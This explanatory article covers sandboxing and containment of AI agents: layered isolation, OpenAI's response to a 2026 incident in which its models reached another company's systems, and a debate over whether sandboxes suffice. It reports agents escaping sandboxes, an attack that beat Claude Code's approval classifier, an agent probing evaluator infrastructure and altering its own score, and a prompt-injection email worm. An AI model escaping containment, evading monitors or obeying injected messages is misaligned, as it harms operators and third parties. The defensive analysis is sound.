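Every layer adds code and settings that may contain mistakes. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* argues that user namespaces, a common extra protection for OS containers, may make them less secure. A user namespace lets a process act as administrator inside the namespace while it remains an ordinary user on the host, which limits what the process can do if it escapes. But it also lets the process use parts of the kernel that Linux normally reserves for administrators, and a flaw in one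 of those parts could let it escape.

One layer can also weaken another. Many WebAssembly runtimes produce machine code while they run, so the seccomp filter around them has to permit system calls that make memory executable, which a stricter filter would forbid. The operator can reduce this problem by compiling the module in advance, but that adds another step to maintain.

Each added layer also brings more settings that can be wrong. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that each layer independently has a 5% chance of being misconfigured. With four layers, the probability that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, while all four are wrong in only about six cases in a million. The combined sandbox will therefore usually hold, but a broken layer can go unnoticed for a long time because the other three still work. Operators need to test each layer separately, for example by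 temporarily allowing a harmless request through the inner layers and checking that the next one blocks it.

The risk a new layer adds depends heavily on where its code runs. A WebAssembly runtime in the guest has no privileges on the host, so a flaw in it usually leaves the attacker no better off than if the converter had run natively. A proxy or supervisor outside the microVM has more power than the program it controls and has to interpret that program's messages, so a flaw in it can create a way out that didn't exist before.

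Combined sandboxes are also less convenient to use. When a job fails, a developer may have to work out which of four layers blocked it. People may bypass a layer that often stops their work, as they may with an inconvenient air gap, and then loosen the others as well.

These objections are reasons to choose layers carefully, but they don't undermine the 2017 argument. A single layer also has undiscovered flaws, and when it fails, no other layer contains the system. The best layers to add run with few privileges, address a threat that at most one existing layer covers, and depend on different code from the existing layers.

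### OpenAI's plan after its 2026 incident

OpenAI came to a similar conclusion after the July 2026 incident in which its models reached another company's systems. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that nobody should assume that any single control is fully robust, and that each security goal should have several overlapping, independent controls spread across prevention, detection and limiting the damage. OpenAI assumes in the report that models may find new flaws and attack the controls.

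OpenAI planned two separate sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. Together they should restrict outgoing traffic to approved destinations and close indirect routes through shared services, cloud systems and private links. High-risk work can use only a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. Neither a sandboxed program nor a compromised service should be able to change its own network limits.

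The plan also requires high-risk or untrusted code from models to run in virtual-machine sandboxes. Services that these sandboxes still need must be isolated, restricted or replaced, so that none offers an easier way around the boundary. During its initial response, OpenAI had already removed the shared package service from the affected research environment.

The two sets of network controls are only partly dissimilar by the standard of the 2017 advice, because both filter traffic and a mistaken list of approved destinations could weaken both. But the cluster's controls should still work if the sandbox is taken over, which is the main purpose of the gateway in the four-layer example. The plan names only virtual machines as protection for the host. By October, OpenAI was also using OS containers, cloud access controls and an offline training environment, according to 虎嗅网. OS containers add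 a different kind of boundary only if they run inside the virtual machine or around its hypervisor process, not if they are used as an alternative to the virtual machine.

To find mistakes in these layers, OpenAI intends to have its own models continuously attack the research environment. Automatic probes will check that the controls still work, and new sensors will monitor the hosts for unusual behaviour. This addresses the problem of broken layers going unnoticed, but the attacking model may miss the same flaws as the developers' other tests. Using several different models and human experts would reduce that risk.

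According to Kitson, OpenAI says its monitoring currently catches all attempts to get around security, but warns that stronger models may find unknown weaknesses. OpenAI can make its monitoring claim only about attempts it has some way of knowing about. It also considers complete isolation infeasible for now, because some monitoring and testing systems need outside connections. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, therefore treats sandboxing as one of several protections, alongside alignment training, safeguards that block dangerous actions, and monitoring.

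OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the work had required substantial engineering effort and significantly delayed its research. In August the company was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind while it tested the new safeguards on smaller runs.

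## How much isolation an AI task needs

Few developers could afford the delay that OpenAI accepted in 2026 for the sake of containment, and most AI tasks don't call for it. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues sorted containment measures by what they cost the people who use them:

- **Light** measures cost about as much as developing and using a software library. An off switch within easy reach costs next to nothing.
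- **Medium** measures noticeably slow the AI down or make it harder to develop.
- **Heavy** measures severely hinder performance, development or usefulness. One proposal would let an AI answer only a small number of multiple-choice questions. Such an AI could hardly talk anyone into releasing it, but it would be much less useful and much harder to study.

Instruction-level emulation is at least medium by these definitions, because making a job take eight times as long is a noticeable compromise. The 2017 paper counted it among the measures with acceptable overhead.

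In a 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues judged most earlier proposals for isolating AI too burdensome for projects that compete with each other. They considered light measures sufficient for the research of that time and doubted that developers would adopt anything more. They also warned that light measures would probably not be enough for AI with a demonstrated ability to improve itself.

### Measures that changed class

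Many users can now run a virtual machine with little effort. Willison (2026) notes that Claude Cowork runs a full virtual machine using support built into macOS and Windows, so office workers can use one without knowing what a hypervisor is.

Cutting a test off from the internet has also become easy, if the test doesn't need it. A physical air gap is still hard to set up, but Inspect now turns off the network in the Docker settings it generates, so testers don't have to do it themselves.

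Removing live web access doesn't hinder an AI that plays an old video game, as in the 2016 thought experiment, but it severely restricts an agent that works on live websites. Anthropic still removed it for its internal evaluations in October 2026, so large developers will accept severe restrictions, at least after something has gone wrong.

The class therefore depends on the task as well as the technology. Restricting an AI to multiple-choice answers would keep a coding agent from doing its job, but it wouldn't hinder an AI taking a multiple-choice test.

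### How many developers use a sandbox

Developers who run coding agents on their own machines can usually choose whether to use a sandbox, so their habits offer a rough test of the 2016 expectation. Prasakis surveyed 80 people before building SideKernel, of whom 68 used coding agents:

| Sandbox use | People | Share of agent users |
|---|---|---|
| Use one now | 26 | 38.2% |
| Used one before | 7 | 10.3% |
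| Never used one | 35 | 51.5% |

Of the 35 who had never used a sandbox, 60% had never considered it, and only about a quarter thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Effort therefore explains less of why people don't use sandboxes than Babcock and colleagues would have predicted. Turning a sandbox on by default will reach people who have never thought of using one, whereas making it easier to use won't.

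Of the 33 current and former users, eight had trouble with ports and other networking, eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty.

Prasakis recruited respondents through professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and Georgia Tech's online forums, and treats the results as informal signals. A third of the sample worked in security, which probably inflates the share who use a sandbox. But Codex sandboxes its commands by default, so some of the 26 respondents who used it may have been using a sandbox without counting it, which would lower the reported share. Even a random sample of 68 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

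Sandboxes can also save users effort. Anthropic's cut permission prompts by 84%, so a user who used to see 100 would now see 16. Cursor's cut them by about 40%, which would leave about 60. The two products allow different actions without approval, so the gap doesn't show that one sandbox is better.

Fewer prompts don't prove that an agent is safer either, because a developer can remove prompts by letting a classifier approve actions. Anthropic made this approach, called auto mode, the default in Claude Code in 2026. According to Willison, the security researcher Johann Rehberger then found an attack on it that worked about 80% of the time. In a few runs, auto mode blocked Claude's attempt to stop the malicious program. Rehberger recommends running unattended coding agents in an OS container, a virtual machine or an operating-system sandbox, with restricted egress and no access to home folders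 or credentials.

### Tooling, host and network

The UK AI Security Institute published a sandboxing protocol in 2025 to help testers choose a suitable level of isolation. It classifies isolation along three axes:

- **Tooling** covers which tools the model may use and whether it can run code.
- **Host** covers how well the sandbox stops the model from escaping to the machine underneath or damaging it.
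- **Network** covers which outside systems the model can contact.

A sandbox can contain some risks well and others poorly. For example, a Firecracker microVM with open internet access protects the host well but does not stop an agent from attacking someone else's website.

The institute released three plugins for Inspect alongside the protocol. Docker Compose is the easiest to start with, Kubernetes runs larger environments and starts or stops OS containers as needed, and Proxmox provides virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. Inspect's current documentation lists several others, including NVIDIA's OpenShell, as well as a `local` option that runs everything on the tester's machine without a sandbox.

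Under the protocol, the technical lead and the senior person responsible for the evaluation make each decision. AISI's *Engineering Playbook* (2026) keeps the principle of matching containment to the risk of the work.

METR's *hardening high risk evals* reduces the choice to two levels, "standard" and "strict". At the strict level, a tester who needs the internet, a GPU or a provider's web search has to request each one as a separate exception. A reviewer can then see from a few lines of settings where the isolation is weaker. With only two levels, though, two "strict" tests with different exceptions may carry very different risks.

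### Three tasks

The protocol's axes lead to quite different sandboxes for different tasks:

| Task | Tooling | Host | Network | Suitable combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer test | None | At little risk, because none of the model's output runs as code | The model's provider | The harness in an OS container, with an allow-list |
| Coding agent on a private repository | Shell, compilers, package manager | The developer's other files and passwords need protection | The model's provider and a package mirror | A microVM with an egress proxy, and OS containers inside it for the project's tests |
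| Cyber-capability evaluation | Hacking tools and administrator rights | Assume the agent will attack it | Practice targets only | gVisor inside microVMs, on a dedicated machine behind a separate gateway |

In a question-and-answer test, the model receives a question and returns text. A virtual machine would add little protection, because the model can't run anything. The tester should still turn off the provider's web search, or the model may look up the answers.

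A question-answering task needs isolation if the scoring program runs the model's answer. For example, if a question asks for a Python function and the scorer checks it by calling it, the model's code runs with whatever access the scorer has. The scorer should instead run the function in an OS container with no network, or in a restricted interpreter if the function is simple enough.

**A coding agent** needs a shell, so most of the protection has to come from the host and network axes. University of Cambridge's *docker sandboxes for agentic ai* describes a suitable arrangement. Each sandbox is a microVM that contains the project's files and its own copy of Docker, so the agent can build and start OS containers without touching those on the host. The developer's other files and passwords stay outside unless the developer brings them in. When the developer signs in to Claude from the sandbox,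 the host stores the login token.

The proxy should name each permitted server exactly. METR's *sandbox network isolation* explains that the strict level rejects patterns such as `*.example.com`, which would admit every server under that name. For a project that contains no secrets, the local sandbox built into Codex or Claude Code may be enough if the developer has turned it on and blocked access to private keys.

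Even an exact list of permitted servers doesn't limit what the agent does on them. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, gives the example of an agent whose permissions let it call a gym's booking service but didn't specify whose reservations it could change. For the private repository, the precaution is an access key that works only for that repository and lets the agent propose changes but not publish them.

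A **cyber evaluation** gives a capable attacker its tools and tells it to use them. The Trail of Bits test, whose conclusion Schneier endorsed, rules out an ordinary virtual machine as the only barrier, and AISI's SandboxEscapeBench does the same for badly configured OS containers. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* recommends a dedicated virtual machine that has OS containers and seccomp inside it and never runs on a staff member's computer or a shared host. It also recommends replacing anything that resembles a production system with a simulation.

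CrowdStrike puts the harness inside the virtual machine. For this task, the institute's arrangement is safer because the harness and its credentials stay outside it. METR goes further by giving the harness only a short-lived token for an internal proxy, so the harness never holds the provider's key.

gVisor should surround the agent's tools but not necessarily the practice targets, which may need a real Linux kernel for the attack to work. The agent and its targets can share an internal network with no outside connection. Testers can install all the software in advance, which removes the need for a package proxy. Inspect has a setting that skips building images and stops with an error if one is missing.

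Cyber evaluations are the tests least likely to benefit from Inspect's default of turning off the network, because they almost always need their own Docker configuration to define the target machines. According to the UK AI Security Institute's documentation, a tester's own configuration replaces the generated one, including the line that turns off the network. Docker then allows outbound internet access by default, so the tester must restore the restriction and check that it works.

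Restricting the network also doesn't remove information already inside the sandbox. The agent identified AISI from domain names in the network settings and security certificates, even though almost all outside access was blocked. It also worked out part of the institute's cloud infrastructure and a timeline of its research, though it would have learned less if the names had been neutral.

### What a sandbox claim should rest on

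Suppose the agent fails to break into any of the practice targets and stays in its sandbox. A company might then claim that the model is not dangerous, or that the sandbox is secure. Singh and colleagues propose a way to check how much such a result supports. They define an "AI sandbox" as the whole bounded experiment around a system, which is closer to Babcock and colleagues' AI container than to a single sandbox. It has eight parts:

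| Part | In the cyber evaluation |
|---|---|
| U, the system under test | The model, with its harness and tools |
| E, the environment | The practice network |
| B, the boundary | The microVMs, the dedicated machine and the gateway |
| C, the conditions testers can vary | The targets, their flaws and the time allowed |
| M, monitoring | Records of commands and network traffic |
| I, intervention | Tripwires and the order to stop |
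| A, preserved evidence | Logs, settings and software versions |
| R, remaining risk | Unknown hypervisor flaws, and attacks nobody tested |

Besides harm to the outside world, their threat model covers attacks on the experiment itself, such as an agent altering its own score.

Singh and colleagues then apply a weakest-link rule. If a claim needs several kinds of evidence with strengths e<sub>1</sub>, e<sub>2</sub>, …, e<sub>n</sub>, then

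strength of the claim ≤ min(e<sub>1</sub>, e<sub>2</sub>, …, e<sub>n</sub>).

Under this rule, excellent isolation can't make up for poor logs, as it could with averaging. For example, the claim that the model couldn't attack a real company needs evidence that the practice network resembles real ones, that the test covered enough kinds of attack, and that the logs are complete. Default settings can make logs incomplete. Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the last 10 megabytes of a command's output and report no error when they drop the rest, so a scorer that reads the output may miss a success near the beginning.

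A record of no escapes is weak evidence that a sandbox is secure. If 300 independent runs produce no escape, the true rate could still be as high as 1% per run, since at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05). Even that limit applies only to the same model with the same settings and the same amount of time. Deliberate attempts by people and models to break the sandbox are better evidence, as are separate tests of each layer.

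A sound claim therefore includes the model, the configuration, the effort spent on attacking it and the remaining risks, not just the fact that the agent ran in a sandbox.

### Whether a sandbox can be enough

After the incidents of 2026, people disagreed about how much improving sandboxes could achieve. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, tries to judge between two camps. Many security specialists blame poor engineering and think known methods would have contained the agents. Many alignment researchers reply that a sufficiently intelligent agent will get around any sandbox, and that a useful sandbox needs openings anyway. They see isolation as a way to gain time and think safety has to come from models without harmful goals and from monitoring that catches models that have them.

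Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, agrees with the security specialists about the failures so far. In Green's view, AI companies had not contained their systems properly, so nobody could tell whether the models or the infrastructure were at fault. Green is particularly critical of OpenAI, where no security team seemed to have clear authority to overrule the researchers who ran training and evaluations. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, thinks a 2025 open-weight model with suitable tools could have escaped in the same way: "This is only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes."

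The pseudonymous forum post *deepy's shortform* suggests combining gVisor with a virtual machine and having no internet-connected proxy, on the grounds that breaking both gVisor and the virtual machine is much harder than finding a bug in a proxy. deepy still worries that agents could use the remaining internal services to coordinate.

The alignment researchers' best argument applies even to a flawless sandbox. Agents need information to be useful, and an internet connection that brings information in can also carry data out. Realistic tests need openings too, because a fully sealed-off agent can easily tell that it is in a test. Green compares this to a prison with impregnable walls and an open front gate. The sandbox forces all traffic through its openings, but somebody still has to inspect that traffic.

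No person could read that much traffic or reliably recognise disguised data in it, so another model has to do it. Green says the developer must then hope that a less capable model can be trusted to contain a more capable one. If nobody knows how to build a trustworthy model, that applies to the guard too. Green cites METR analysts who used a model to review an agent's transcripts and found that the reviewing model often adopted the agent's point of view uncritically.

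Security specialists can answer that few tasks need unrestricted internet access. A coding agent can use a package mirror, and a research agent can often work from stored web pages. A guard model also doesn't have to make the final decision about an action. Green describes Muse, Meta's personal agent, in which classifiers assess each action but the decision is made by a separate program with fixed rules that runs outside the sandbox. Such a program could refuse every payment to a new recipient, however persuasive the agent's reasons were.

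This answer is convincing for tasks whose needs are known in advance. It is weaker for frontier research, as an OpenAI security engineer quoted by Green explains. Thousands of researchers there constantly add tools and change dependencies, and any change can undo an assumption that the security depended on. The controls have to hold even though these faults, which may be ordinary, will keep recurring.

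Green adds that an agent may obey the wrong person, a danger neither camp addresses. A personal agent reads messages from strangers and can send messages itself, so an attacker could write an email that makes the agent forward it to its owner's contacts, whose agents would do the same. Each agent would stay inside its sandbox and use only the permissions it was meant to have. Green expects such a worm to hit even Muse eventually, and compares efforts to teach models to distrust instructions with the long struggle against spam and viruses.

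The security specialists better explain the 2026 failures, and the alignment researchers better explain what would remain after fixing them. Little would remain for a question-and-answer test, but a good deal would remain for an agent that reads strangers' messages and acts on live systems.

Better sandboxes could increase the danger if companies treat them as sufficient. deepy worries that OpenAI's pause in training would last only until its security improved, even if no one had made progress on alignment. A company could meet this objection by requiring evidence about both the sandbox and the model's behaviour before it resumes training.
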